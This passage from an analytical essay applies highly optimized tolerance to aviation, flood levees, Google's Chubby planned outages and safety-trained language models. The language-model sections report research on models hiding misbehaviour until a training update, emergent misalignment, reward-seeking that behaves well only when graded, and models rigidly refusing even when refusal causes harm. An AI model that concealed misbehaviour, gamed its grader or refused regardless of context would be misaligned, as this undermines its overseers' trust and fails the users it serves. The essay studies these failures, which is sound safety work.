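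But Amalberti's conclusion holds only if these harms outweigh the benefit of the protection, and his premises don't establish that. A driver who relies on automatic brakes may be less careful but still safer than a driver without them. On Norwegian railways, accidents per train-kilometre fell by more than 80% between 1962 and 2011. The rate rose slightly in 2010 and 2011, but Elvik and Voll thought it might only be returning to normal after an unusually low period.

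Airlines have done better than Amalberti expected. Barnett (2015) estimated that in rich countries the risk of death per flight halved in every decade of the jet age. Insurance Journal's *Commercial Air Travel Passenger Death Rate Continues to Decline* (2020) quotes Barnett's later finding that the latest ten-year improvement was closer to a factor of three, and that progress had "not slackened at all". In the safest group of countries, one passenger died per 33.1 million boardings between 2008 and 2017. If a disaster kills everyone on board, Amalberti's limit would mean one death per two million boardings, about 16 times the risk these airlines achieved.

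These figures rule out a barrier at the level he proposed, but they don't show that every measure against small errors helped, because better aircraft could have made up for some loss of skill among pilots. A direct test would compare otherwise similar crews who had more or fewer chances to make and correct small errors. Crashes are too rare to use in this comparison, so researchers would have to test the crews in simulators.

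The Baker panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) warned that people can become complacent and "forget to be afraid" after a long period without a major accident. Texas City shows that small failures don't reliably prevent complacency. The refinery had frequent leaks, and 23 workers had died there in the 30 years before the explosion. Many employees feared a catastrophe, but the managers who controlled the budget did not act on enough of the warnings.

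If small errors are valuable because they give people practice, a company can provide that practice safely with a simulator, where operators can overfill a tower, see what goes wrong and try again. Operators at Texas City had no simulator for rehearsing start-ups or other unusual situations, and BP had cut the central training staff from 28 people to eight.

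## Flood levees and very reliable online services

A levee is an embankment that keeps a river off its floodplain. Because it stops ordinary floods, people build on the land behind it. A large flood then does more harm because more people and property are in its way. Large floods need not become more frequent, though, because the river does not store up floodwater the way a forest accumulates fuel.

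The American geographer Gilbert White described the problem in 1945, in a study of how people adjust to floods. Researchers now call it the levee effect or the safe development paradox. They use "exposure" to mean the people and property that a flood could reach.

Disasters can illustrate the effect, but they are less useful for measuring it. In 1964, engineers built levees at the village of Char Jabbar in Bangladesh, and many people moved in behind them. A cyclone drove water over the levees in November 1970, and about 6,000 people there died. But the same cyclone killed at least 300,000 people along the coast, many of them in places without levees, so the death toll at Char Jabbar doesn't show how much harm the new settlement added.

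### How much building cancels a levee's benefit

Suppose a river floods a town ten times a century. Nine of the floods do 5 million of damage each and the tenth does 55 million, for a total of 100 million a century, or an average of 1 million a year. A levee then stops the nine smaller floods. Floods become ten times rarer, but the average yearly loss falls only to 0.55 million, because the worst flood still gets through. If the value of property exposed to flooding then grows by a factor g, the loss becomes 0.55g million a year and returns to 1 million when g = 1/0.55, or about 1.82.

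| Situation | Floods per century | Average damage per flood (millions) | Loss per year (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Levee, no new building | 1 | 55 | 0.55 |
| Levee, exposure up by 82% | 1 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Levee, exposure tripled | 1 | 165 | 1.65 |

At the break-even point, floods are a tenth as frequent as before but do ten times as much damage on average, so total losses are unchanged. New building multiplies the average damage by only 1.82. The remaining factor of 5.5 is a selection effect, because the levee stops the mild floods but not the severe one. If all ten floods had done equal damage, exposure could have grown tenfold before the town's losses returned to their old level.

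If a "large" failure is one that causes a loss above 80 million, then at the break-even point the rate of large failures has risen from zero to one per century, although the river behaves exactly as before.

This comparison somewhat understates the levee's benefit, because the town might have grown anyway and only the extra growth is attributable to the levee. If exposure would have risen by half without the levee, the yearly loss would have reached 1.5 million, and the levee would reduce losses unless exposure grew more than 2.7-fold. At the break-even point, 82% more property shares the same total loss, so the expected loss per building is 45% lower. The cost of building and maintaining the levee reduces its net benefit.

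### A model town by a river

Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues (2013), in *Socio-hydrology*, built a model in which people both respond to floods and change them. Its imaginary town, WetTown, earns more from trade the closer it is to the river. After a flood, people become more aware of the danger and tend to move away. They also raise the levee if the damage exceeded the cost of raising it and they can afford it. Awareness halves about every 15 years, and a flood adds only half as much awareness if people respond by raising the levee. A town that relies on levees therefore tends to move back towards the river.

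With the settings in the paper, the fraction of the town that a flood destroys is

F = 1 − exp(−(W + 0.5H) / (0.01D))

where W is the height of the water without a levee, H is the height of the levee and D is the town's distance from the river, all in metres. The town floods only if W + 0.5H is greater than H. The term 0.5H represents water that can no longer spread over the floodplain and so rises higher between the levees. In this model, a town therefore needs a 10-metre levee to keep out water that would otherwise have stood 5 metres high.

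The formula gives these losses for two versions of the town:

| High water without a levee | No levee, 2,000 metres from the river | 10-metre levee, 1,000 metres from the river |
|---|---|---|
| 5 metres | 22% | None |
| 6 metres | 26% | 67% |

The protected town goes from no damage to losing two thirds of its property when the water rises one more metre. If the town had stayed 2,000 metres from the river, it would have lost 42%, so the higher water and the move towards the river both contribute to the loss.

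In this model, levees make floods higher, an effect White's argument doesn't require. Di Baldassarre and colleagues cite a study of 203 river gauges in Illinois and Iowa that found considerably higher water where there were levees. But the half metre of extra water per metre of levee is a value they chose for their example.

Di Baldassarre and colleagues simulated 2,000 years in a town called WetTown with cheap, moderately priced and very expensive levees. When levees were very expensive, the town never became rich enough to build them, and it flooded often but mildly. When they were cheap, it had fewer floods, but some were catastrophic. The town with cheap levees grew least if levees lost about half their height in 200 years, but it grew most, despite its disasters, if they lost only about 5%. They describe the model as an educated hypothesis, not a tool for predicting what will happen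 in a particular place.

### Protected and unprotected banks of the Jamuna

The Jamuna River in Bangladesh offers something close to a natural experiment, because a government levee has run along its west bank but not its east bank since the 1960s. Researchers compared a protected rural area with an unprotected one. They also compared the town of Sirajganj with Gaibandha, which has a weaker levee.

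In August 2017, the river reached a record height and flooded 59% of the protected territory and 55% of the unprotected territory. In the countryside, 3 people per 100,000 died in the protected area and 1 per 100,000 in the unprotected area. In the towns, the rates were 2 per 100,000 in Sirajganj and 1 per 100,000 in Gaibandha. The researchers suggested that people who seldom see floods prepare less for them.

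Death rates were higher in the protected areas, as the levee effect predicts, but they are based on very few deaths. In the rural areas, the rates imply roughly three deaths among about 111,000 protected inhabitants and one or two among about 146,000 unprotected ones. In the towns, they imply about three deaths and one, respectively. One accident, such as a boat capsizing, could have reversed either comparison. Literacy and other conditions also differed between the areas.

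The evidence on exposure is firmer. Over about 30 years, population density in another pair of districts rose by 22 people per square kilometre a year on the protected side, to 1,730, and by 10 a year on the unprotected side, to 1,100. These figures imply growth of about 62% and 38%, so the protected district ended up about 18% denser than it would have been at the unprotected district's growth rate. That is well below the 82% in the example, but the example's damage figures are invented, the comparison begins about two decades after the levee was built, and the value of property may have grown faster than the population. The protected areas also suffered less damage in ordinary years and had more economic growth.

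### Does building follow levees elsewhere?

Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, combined records of thousands of American levee systems with about 70 years of land-use data. Once a levee was in place, urban growth accelerated more on the floodplain behind it than in the surrounding county. This comparison helps separate the effect of levees from general growth. In some counties, though, growth slowed after the levee was built. The effect was stronger in the central and western United States, and the researchers think regulation may have gradually reversed it. They measured urban expansion but did not measure flood losses.

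Even the mapped boundary of a flood zone may have a similar effect. The Association of State Floodplain Managers' *How the ‘Safe Development Paradox’ Shapes Risky Floodplain Growth* (2025) describes an analysis of more than 2,300 American counties in which development concentrated just outside official high-risk flood zones. As much as 24% of all development lay within 250 metres of such a zone. That percentage means little without knowing what share of buildable land lies equally close, but the concern is reasonable because floods can extend beyond the mapped zones.

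Most case studies report the levee effect. *When risk reduction backfires* (Fusinato, Kobiyama and Madruga de Brito, 2026) reviewed 56 studies published since 2001. About 70% presented conclusive evidence of the effect, and only three (about 5%) found that it was absent or had been mitigated. Researchers tend to study places where they suspect a problem, so these figures don't show that most levees do net harm. Fusinato and colleagues also found that 43% of the studies looked only at exposure, which they consider insufficient because people in a growing town may also become better prepared.

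Building on land protected from floods can also reduce a river's capacity. In Japan, engineers completed a channel in 1924 that diverted floodwater from the Shinano River before it reached the city of Niigata. Because the flood risk was lower, the city reclaimed land from the river in the 1930s and 1940s, which narrowed it. According to Ishiwatari, Fukuwatari and Kawasaki (2026), in *Short-term optimization, long-term vulnerability*, this made a second diversion channel necessary, which opened in 1972 and cost 365 billion yen (about $2.4 billion). They estimate the net loss from the whole sequence at up to 12 trillion yen, more than thirty times the cost of the second channel, so the estimate depends heavily on what else they counted. Each reclamation project looked profitable when planners assessed it alone.

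### When the second flood is bigger

*The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management* (Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues, 2022) compares 26 pairs of floods and 19 pairs of droughts. The two events in each pair struck the same area, on average 16 years apart. The study uses data from local specialists to score whether the hazard, the exposure, people's vulnerability and the resulting harm rose or fell from the first event to the second.

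Vulnerability fell between the two events in 80% of the pairs, usually because people had learned from the first. In Piura, Peru, 366 people died in a flood in 1998 and 159 in a slightly smaller one in 2017, although the population had grown. New forecasts and evacuation exercises helped.

Harm increased in almost all of the seven pairs in which the second event was far more severe than the first. In Malmö, Sweden, a cloudburst in 2014 overwhelmed the sewers and did about €66 million of damage, compared with €6 million in a milder flood a few years earlier. Levees, sewers and reservoirs work up to a certain limit, which these events exceeded.

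This is strong evidence that protection often fails against unprecedented events, but it doesn't show that protection made the damage worse. A far larger flood would usually do more damage in an unprotected place too. To isolate the levee's effect, researchers would need to know what the same flood would have done without the levee.

Two floods did less damage than earlier floods in the same places, despite a greater hazard. On the Danube in Germany and Austria, the peak flow in 2013 was 31% higher than in 2002, but damage fell from €4 billion to €2.32 billion. Between the floods, the two countries spent about €3.6 billion on structures, warnings, new building codes and other measures. In Barcelona, damage from heavy rain fell from €33.6 million in 1995 to €3.5 million in 2018. Kreibich and colleagues count the 2018 storm as more hazardous because it brought 45 millimetres of rain, compared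 with 38 in 1995. But the 2018 rain fell over 21 hours rather than four, which made it easier for drains to carry away. The Danube is therefore the more convincing success.

A levee can also lower total losses while making its own failure more damaging. In 2016, UC Davis reported on a study of the Sny Island levee district on the Mississippi, where levees prevented an average of $51 million in flood damage a year. The study also found that long-term damage after a breach could be far worse than if the levees had never existed.

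### Why Google took a working service down

Programmers can become as dependent on a reliable service as homeowners are on a levee. Google's Chubby is a lock service, which lets computers working on the same job agree on which of them is in charge. Google's programs also use it to find one another on the network. Each installation usually has five copies, one of which is the master. If the master fails, the others elect a new one, often within seconds.

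*The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (2006) reports 61 outages of the service in a combined 700 days of operation across several installations. All but nine lasted less than 30 seconds, too short to affect most programs much.

Google's developers tended to treat Chubby as if it were always available. One team built a system in which hundreds of machines began a recovery procedure lasting tens of minutes whenever Chubby elected a new master. This made a failure last a hundred times as long and affect a hundred times as many machines, multiplying the lost machine-minutes by 10,000. Other developers wrote programs that shut down when notified of a new master, although the notice was only meant to prompt a check for changes.

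At first, Google's engineers reviewed other teams' plans, supplied code that shielded programs from short outages, and used each real outage to look for programs that depended too heavily on Chubby. These measures evidently weren't enough for the global installation, whose five copies are spread widely around the world. It failed so rarely that teams kept adding programs that couldn't work without it, and users noticed when it did fail.

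Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter from its book on running large services, explains that people rely on the performance they actually get, whatever the provider has promised. Google's engineers therefore cause a controlled outage of its Chubby service if real failures haven't brought availability below the target by the end of a quarter. A target of 99.99%, for example, would allow about 13 minutes of downtime in a quarter.

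Suppose teams add two unsafe dependencies a month and a real outage comes once every two years. That outage breaks 48 programs at once. With a planned outage every quarter, no more than six break at once. The total number of breakages over two years is the same unless teams learn to avoid the mistake, much as the total number of topplings in the sandpile stays the same when a controller triggers small cascades. But engineers can end a planned outage as soon as something important breaks, and the people who wrote the faulty code are likely to remember how it works.

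A planned outage limits exposure to Chubby's failures but doesn't make them less likely, whereas a prescribed burn removes fuel that would feed the next fire. No government could flood a town every few years to limit exposure to floods, but planners in California and the Netherlands have removed or lowered some levees to give rivers more room.

### Does deliberate failure testing prevent large outages?

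Many software companies now cause failures on purpose, usually to find out whether their systems recover. Netflix made the practice famous with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down servers at random during working hours. Google distinguishes this testing from Chubby's planned outages, which are meant to keep users from expecting too much, but notes that the testing can also help with that.

Such tests are likely to find dangerous faults. Chubby's engineers found many bugs in the code that takes over after a master fails, code that runs far less often than the rest. In 2014, Ding Yuan and colleagues at the University of Toronto examined 198 failures in five widely used data systems. In 92% of the catastrophic ones, the software had detected an initial, non-fatal error and then handled it badly. Simple tests of the error-handling code could have caught the underlying fault in 58% of the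 catastrophic failures.

These figures show what testing could have prevented, not how much it actually reduces large outages. Google's account of Chubby gives no outage figures from before and after the change. In a 2021 survey by Gremlin, which sells tools for failure testing, teams that frequently tested reported higher availability than teams that never did. But that may be because well-run teams are more likely to test, and availability mostly reflects ordinary outages. There appears to be no controlled comparison of the rate of large outages with and without deliberate testing.

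Testing also tends to cover failures that engineers have already imagined. In October 2021, a faulty command during maintenance disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another, taking its services down worldwide for about six hours. The company had long rehearsed the loss of whole regions, but never the loss of the network that joined them all. Its engineers wrote afterwards that the rehearsals helped them restore services without an overload.

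## Safety-trained language models: robust to expected faults, fragile to others?

Developers of language models also prepare mainly for failures they can imagine. Before they release a model, they use examples they have collected or written to train it to refuse dangerous requests and avoid other known faults. Highly optimized tolerance (HOT) suggests that such a model could become very reliable on requests like those examples and fragile on other requests. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have found plenty of fragility in safety-trained models, but much less evidence that the safety training caused it.

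### What safety training optimises

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Developers then train it on example conversations with good answers. Many add reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from these comparisons to score answers by predicted preference, and developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Some versions replace part of the human judgment with written principles or automatic checks.

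A common objective for this last stage is to maximise

J = E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π, π₀)

where x is a request from the training set, y is the model's answer, r is the score and E is the average over requests and answers. KL measures how far the answers of the current model π have drifted from those of the model π₀ that entered this stage, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

The average score corresponds to the average loss in HOT's budget example. Common kinds of request affect it most, and requests missing from the training set don't affect it at all. But in the budget example, protecting against one hazard had no effect on the others. A language model uses the same parameters for many kinds of request, so training on one kind also changes its answers to others. A model that learns to refuse a request in English may also refuse it in French, or start to refuse harmless requests that look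 similar. The theory can't predict which effect will be larger.

### Three conditions for a HOT model

If HOT describes safety-trained models, three things should be true of them:

1. The model is strong on designed-for disturbances, such as plainly worded harmful requests.
2. It is unusually sensitive to other disturbances and to small internal changes.
3. It is more sensitive to these than it was before the safety training.

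There is a trade-off only if the last condition holds, and researchers seldom measure it. Suppose that before safety training, a model answers 90% of harmful requests, whether their wording is familiar or not. After training, it answers 2% of the familiar ones and 30% of the unfamiliar ones. The training has made it safer on both, although it looks brittle because it now fails 15 times as often on unfamiliar wording as on familiar wording. There would be a trade-off if it now answered 95% of the unfamiliar requests, or if it mishandled emergencies that it used to handle well.

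The comparison should use the absolute failure rate under each disturbance. A model that already answers nearly every harmful request can't get much worse, so measuring only the increase in its failure rate would make it look robust.

### Noise and compression

Companies often compress a model by storing its parameters with fewer bits, which makes it cheaper to run. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that Meta had already safety-trained. They also added random noise to its parameters or to its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. Two automatic judges assessed whether the model's answers to harmful requests were harmful.

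| Disturbance | Harmful answers (HarmBench judge) | Harmful answers (Llama Guard judge) | Accuracy on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 8.3% | 67.8% |
| Parameters compressed to 4 bits | 21.0% | 18.3% | 65.3% |
| Parameters and activations compressed to 4 bits | 25.7% | 37.0% | 56.0% |
| Strongest parameter noise | 16.7% | 22.3% | 59.9% |
| Activation noise of 10% | 25.7% | 37.3% | 56.9% |

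Every disturbance made the model less safe, but it is less clear whether safety was more sensitive than general accuracy. By the HarmBench judge's count, harmful answers more than doubled under the heavier compression. The share of harmful requests that the model resisted fell from 89% to 74%, a relative drop of 17%, and general accuracy also fell by 17%. Parameter noise reduced accuracy by 12% and resistance by 7%. By the Llama Guard judge's count, however, safety suffered more than accuracy in every row. The two judges' counts differed most under Liu and colleagues' strongest activation noise, at 23% and 63% harmful answers, perhaps because the model's text had begun to break down.

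The milder compression is the clearest case. Both judges found about twice as many harmful answers after it, while accuracy fell by less than three percentage points. A company that checked only accuracy might miss the increase in harmful answers.

Liu and colleagues then gave the original model 100 more steps of ordinary safety training and repeated five of the disturbances. Harmful answers became rarer under all five. Under the heavier compression, they fell from 25.7% to 14.7% by the HarmBench count, and the increase caused by compression shrank from 15 percentage points to 8. If further optimisation against expected requests made safety more fragile, both figures should have risen. But the model already had safety training, so the experiment measures only the effect of adding more.

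It is also possible to train for the noise itself. Liu and colleagues measure fragility with a robustness gap,

gap = E[f(θ + ρv)] − f(θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, f is its loss on safety examples, v is random noise and ρ is the size of the noise. Ordinary training lowers f(θ) and takes no account of what happens nearby. Liu and colleagues added a short final stage that compares the loss at slightly altered versions of the parameters and moves towards settings whose neighbours are also safe. This took about 13% more training time and lowered harmful answers under the heavier compression from 14.7% to 12.3%. Without any disturbance, harmful answers went from 6.7% to 7.0%, a difference of about one request in 300. The extra protection therefore cost very little, as risk-averse design did in the forest.

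### When the safe action becomes harmful

Leaving a running process alone is usually safe, but if the process is ransomware encrypting a company's files, the safe action is to stop it. Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, tested 12 ordinary models on 351 multiple-choice scenarios of this kind. Each scenario had two versions, and the second added an update that made the usually safe action harmful. Choi and Kwon counted how often models that answered the first version correctly kept the same answer in the second, and did the same with commonsense questions unrelated to safety.

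| Model | Kept the old answer, safety | Kept the old answer, commonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.6% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.8% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.2% | 15.4% |
| Average of all 12 | 32.4% | 15.1% |

All 12 models kept the old answer more often on safety scenarios, though for Qwen3-32B the difference was tiny. Scenarios about dividing scarce resources fit HOT especially well. The models did best on these before the update (93.8% correct) and kept the old answer most often after it (37.5%).

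Choi and Kwon examined written answers from 11 models. Ten of the models acknowledged the update in every failure, so misreading doesn't explain most of these failures. In about three quarters of the failures, the model stated that it would refuse that kind of action whatever the situation.

Some of this rigidity may be sensible. The model can't check the update, and someone who wanted it to shut down a company's software could invent a ransomware attack. Safety scenarios may also be harder than commonsense ones for reasons unrelated to training. To find out whether safety training caused the gap, researchers would have to test each model on the same pairs of scenarios before and after that training.

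Models also tend to repeat familiar answers in tasks unrelated to safety. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, gave six models altered versions of 50 well-known programming problems. When they deleted most of the description, the models' programs still passed the original tests in 85% of cases, largely because a descriptive function name identified the problem. When they reversed the task by changing a word such as "max" to "min", correct programs should have failed the original tests, but only 54% of the models' programs did. Some of those failures were probably ordinary mistakes, since the models also failed roughly 8–15% of the unaltered problems. Heavy training of any kind may therefore make a model more likely to miss exceptions, and safety training may be one case of this.

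Filters can have the same weakness. Choi and Kwon wrote 24 scenarios in which an AI agent's usually safe action would be catastrophic. Standard filters, which check whether an action looks dangerous, caught none of them. A checker that also used information about the current situation caught all 24 and raised no false alarms, but 24 hand-checked cases are too few to estimate how well it would work in practice.

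### Models built to misbehave after an update

Developers keep updating their models, so a model that is safe today must stay safe after the next round of training. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no amount of testing a model's answers can guarantee that it will.

A network with just two parameters shows why. It multiplies its input by a and then by b. The output equals the input whether a and b are both 1 or a is 100 and b is 0.01, so no test of inputs and outputs can distinguish these two networks. But a training step changes each parameter in proportion to the other. Suppose the input is 1 and a step of size 0.01 is meant to lower the output slightly. In the first network, both parameters fall to 0.99 and the output becomes about 0.98. In the second, a barely changes but b falls from 0.01 to −0.99, so the output becomes about −99.

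A large network has far more freedom of this kind. Bakman and colleagues proved that a model with enough parameters can contain any amount of misbehaviour that stays hidden until a single training step on harmless data. They also built language models that passed standard tests of privacy, honesty and refusal but failed them after one such step, and found that larger models could contain more hidden misbehaviour.

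The researchers deliberately trained these models to fail, so the experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it does in ordinary models. It isn't evidence for HOT, because the weakness did not come from optimisation against expected requests. It does mean that good test results before an update are weak evidence about how the model will behave afterwards.

### Narrow lessons with broad effects

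In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that further training on a narrow task can make an ordinary safety-trained model misbehave in many other areas. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts how a model further trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code begins to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answers unrelated to code. The broad effect largely disappears when the training data presents the same code as material for a security course, so the intention the code implies seems to matter, not just the code itself.

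The 2026 study traced the effect to a small set of patterns in the model's activations that existed before the extra training. Four unrelated kinds of bad training data worked through the same patterns. When the researchers blocked these patterns throughout the extra training, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. When they strengthened the patterns in a model without extra training, misaligned answers rose to as much as 45.4%. Safety training had evidently made this behaviour rare without removing the patterns that produce it.

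These were ordinary models given abnormal training, so the results are better evidence of how easily training can undo safety than of how often users will see such behaviour. A few thousand examples are very few compared with what a model has already learned from, which fits the HOT condition about small changes. The dependence on implied intention fits less well, because a gap in a firebreak in a HOT forest does the same harm whatever caused it.

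Some evidence also suggests that the weak points are older than the safety training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misbehaviour spreads to some questions much more than others. They could predict which ones from the model's activations before the narrow training, using either the finished model or the earlier version that had only learned to predict text. Safety training could still have made the weak points worse, but it probably didn't create the whole pattern.

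### Comparisons with the model before training

The best-known demonstration of a real trade-off comes from image recognition. In 2019, Dong Yin and colleagues trained image classifiers on pictures with random noise. These classifiers did better than ordinary ones on noisy pictures but worse on pictures with fog or altered contrast. Noise mostly disturbs fine detail, so the classifiers had learned to rely on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog and contrast changes disturb.

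Yin and colleagues also found that a more varied mix of alterations in training could reduce the trade-off. Soon afterwards, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues combined several random alterations in each training picture, which lowered the average error over 15 kinds of corruption, including fog and contrast. The trade-off came from preparing for too few kinds of disturbance.

Such comparisons are rare for language models. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared the small model Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. The safety-trained version resisted two kinds of attempted misuse better, but the success rate of a third kind rose from 36% to 67%. This is what HOT predicts, although the comparison covers only one pair of models and protection improved on two of the three measures.

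Other safety training has worked beyond the tests it targeted. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery, one at a time. The best methods also reduced the same failure on a test the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger, while leaving general ability largely intact. These results count against the idea that a fix works only on the examples used to develop it. But the new tests measured the same failure each method targeted, so they don't rule out that fixing one failure made a quite different one more likely.

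### Do larger models become less fragile?

Larger models often improve on expected and unexpected inputs at the same time, which would be surprising if optimisation always produced fragility. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered exam questions without changing the right answer, for example by adding typos, spaces or extra text. They recorded the worst-case drop in accuracy for each kind of change.

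| Model | Average fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 5.1 |

The largest Qwen model was the most robust of its family, but the middle one was the least robust, so robustness didn't rise steadily with size. The larger Llama model's advantage over the smaller one was greatest on added text and on stray characters around the question. On typos and similar changes to words, its accuracy fell by 7.1 points, compared with 9.4 for the smaller model.

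The kind of change made to a prompt seems to matter more than the model's size. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested four models on 4,473 altered versions of 100 school mathematics problems. The stronger models coped well with rewording and new formatting. All four did badly when the prompt contained conflicting instructions. When a problem rested on an impossible premise, they usually calculated an answer instead of pointing out the impossibility.

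Models thus seem to get better at ignoring irrelevant changes before they get better at noticing relevant ones. The same pattern appears in the ransomware scenarios and the reversed programming problems. Neither study isolates the effect of safety training, but together they suggest that some of the fragility in safety-trained models is common to language models in general.

### Reasons instead of lists

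Developers have begun to rely less on lists of expected faults. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should behave in certain ways, though it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, around five values. OpenAI argues that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, and it is exploring ways to teach models the reasons behind the principles.

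A model that has learned only the rule "don't interfere with running processes" will get the ransomware case wrong, while one that has learned that the rule exists to prevent damage has a chance of getting it right. In HOT terms, this protection wouldn't depend on knowing where the sparks will land. But someone can argue with a reason, and a model that makes exceptions for real emergencies may also make them for invented ones. Both companies have kept some firm limits.

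The two documents state an intention, and experiments are needed to show its effect. OpenAI chose a set of traits, such as truthfulness, sensitivity to risk and willingness to accept correction, and wrote realistic conversations that test them in health, law, engineering and other fields. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning on such conversations improved OpenAI's models on several tests of alignment. Samyani and Jozdien then repeated the experiment with their own data. On the open model GPT-OSS-20B, the training also improved behaviour in fields it had not covered and made the model more robust to adversarial prompts. The effect was much weaker on other models, perhaps because the data was not good enough to improve newer models, which also had less room to improve. These results are direct evidence that training can improve a model's behaviour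 on both expected and unexpected inputs, but not that it reliably does.

### Varied training and reward-seeking

But varied training may also encourage reward-seeking, in which a model aims at whatever the grader will score highly instead of at the task itself. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that more variety, with the same total amount of training, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

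Training on more kinds of task favors reward-seeking over habits that help with only one kind. Suppose developers divide 10,000 training steps equally among 10 kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind can grow stronger during 1,000 of those steps, while reward-seeking can grow stronger during all 10,000. With 1,000 kinds of task, each narrow habit has only 10 steps. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate by the end of training even if it is very rare at first.

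But the same count favours honesty if honest answers also score well in every kind of task. Reward-seeking and honesty compete only where they lead to different answers. If the grader mistakenly gives a dishonest answer a high score there, training favours reward-seeking over honesty. More varied training therefore makes accurate grading more important. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a comparable effect with bad examples. Spreading a fixed number of them over more subjects increased broad misalignment rather than diluting it.

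A reward-seeking model could do well on every test its developers grade and still misbehave when it predicts that it won't be graded. Varied training could thus remove many small gaps in a model's protection but leave one large gap that no ordinary test would find.

It is unclear how often this happens. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in a training run more often favored what they had learned their grader would reward over what users or developers wanted. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. The models and their training differ a great deal, so both results could be right.

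### How well HOT fits

Safety-trained models do well on the faults their developers expected, but not as well as a designed forest, where fires near the usual sparks stay tiny. Llama-3-8B-Instruct still answered about one in ten plainly harmful requests. On Choi and Kwon's scenarios, the models averaged between 83% and 94% correct before the update, depending on the category.

Safety-trained models are also fragile in ways that ordinary tests miss, especially when they are compressed or when following the usual rule does harm. It is less certain that safety is unusually fragile, because mathematics and programming show similar weaknesses and the answer for compression depends partly on the judge.

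There is little evidence that safety training made models more fragile. It did make Qwen3-4B more fragile to one kind of misuse. But the extra training steps on Llama-3-8B-Instruct helped under every disturbance tested, and training on broad traits partly succeeded. For now, HOT is more useful for deciding where developers should look for failures than for judging whether safety training increases them.

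Developers could settle much of this question, since they keep versions of their models from before and after safety training. They would need to test both versions on disturbances the training team had never seen and compare how often each fails severely. Severe failures are usually too rare for an ordinary test to measure.

### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

A test of 1,000 requests can easily miss a failure that will occur many times among millions of users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to estimate such failures in advance. The method relies on the fact that a model's answers vary, so a request that looks safe on one try still has some probability of producing the harmful behaviour. If that probability is 1 in 1,000 and users send the request 1,000 times, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

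The researchers estimate this probability for each test request and rank the requests from most to least dangerous. Among 1,000 requests, the tenth most dangerous marks the top 1% and the most dangerous marks the top 0.1%. They extrapolate from the increase between these two points to forecast the top 0.001%, the most dangerous request they would expect among 100,000.

This could reveal a trade-off that doesn't show up in average results. In the invented example below, the number of zeros in the odds shrinks by a constant factor each time the choice of requests becomes ten times more selective.

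| Request | Before safety training | After safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% (measured) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Top 0.1% (measured) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Top 0.01% (forecast) | 1 in 178 | 1 in 100 |
| Top 0.001% (forecast) | 1 in 49 | 1 in 10 |

In a test of 1,000 requests, the trained model looks safer than the untrained model at both measured points, by a factor of 10,000 at one and 10 at the other. Among 100,000 requests, however, the trained model's worst request is about five times as likely to produce harm as the untrained model's. The trained model would have remained safer throughout if its odds of harm had risen no faster than the untrained model's.

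Such forecasts can work, which suggests that many rare failures lie on the same smooth curve as more common ones. If so, those rare failures are partly predictable, and a fall in common failures gives some information about the tail. But the method can't predict a separate kind of failure, like the dragon kings in the network models, if nothing in the test set resembles it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* acknowledges that the forecasts can be sensitive to the choice of test requests. They are most useful for rare outcomes of requests that developers expect, and least useful for the unexpected disturbances that matter most in HOT.

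## Patching AI systems after common faults

The number of severe failures also depends on how people use a model, and a successful patch can change how they use it. Users notice a fault, the developer retrains the model or adds a filter, and visible mistakes become rarer. Users then give the model longer and harder tasks and check less of its work. After a few rounds, the model may be doing work that nobody would have trusted it with at the start.

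### What could build up between failures

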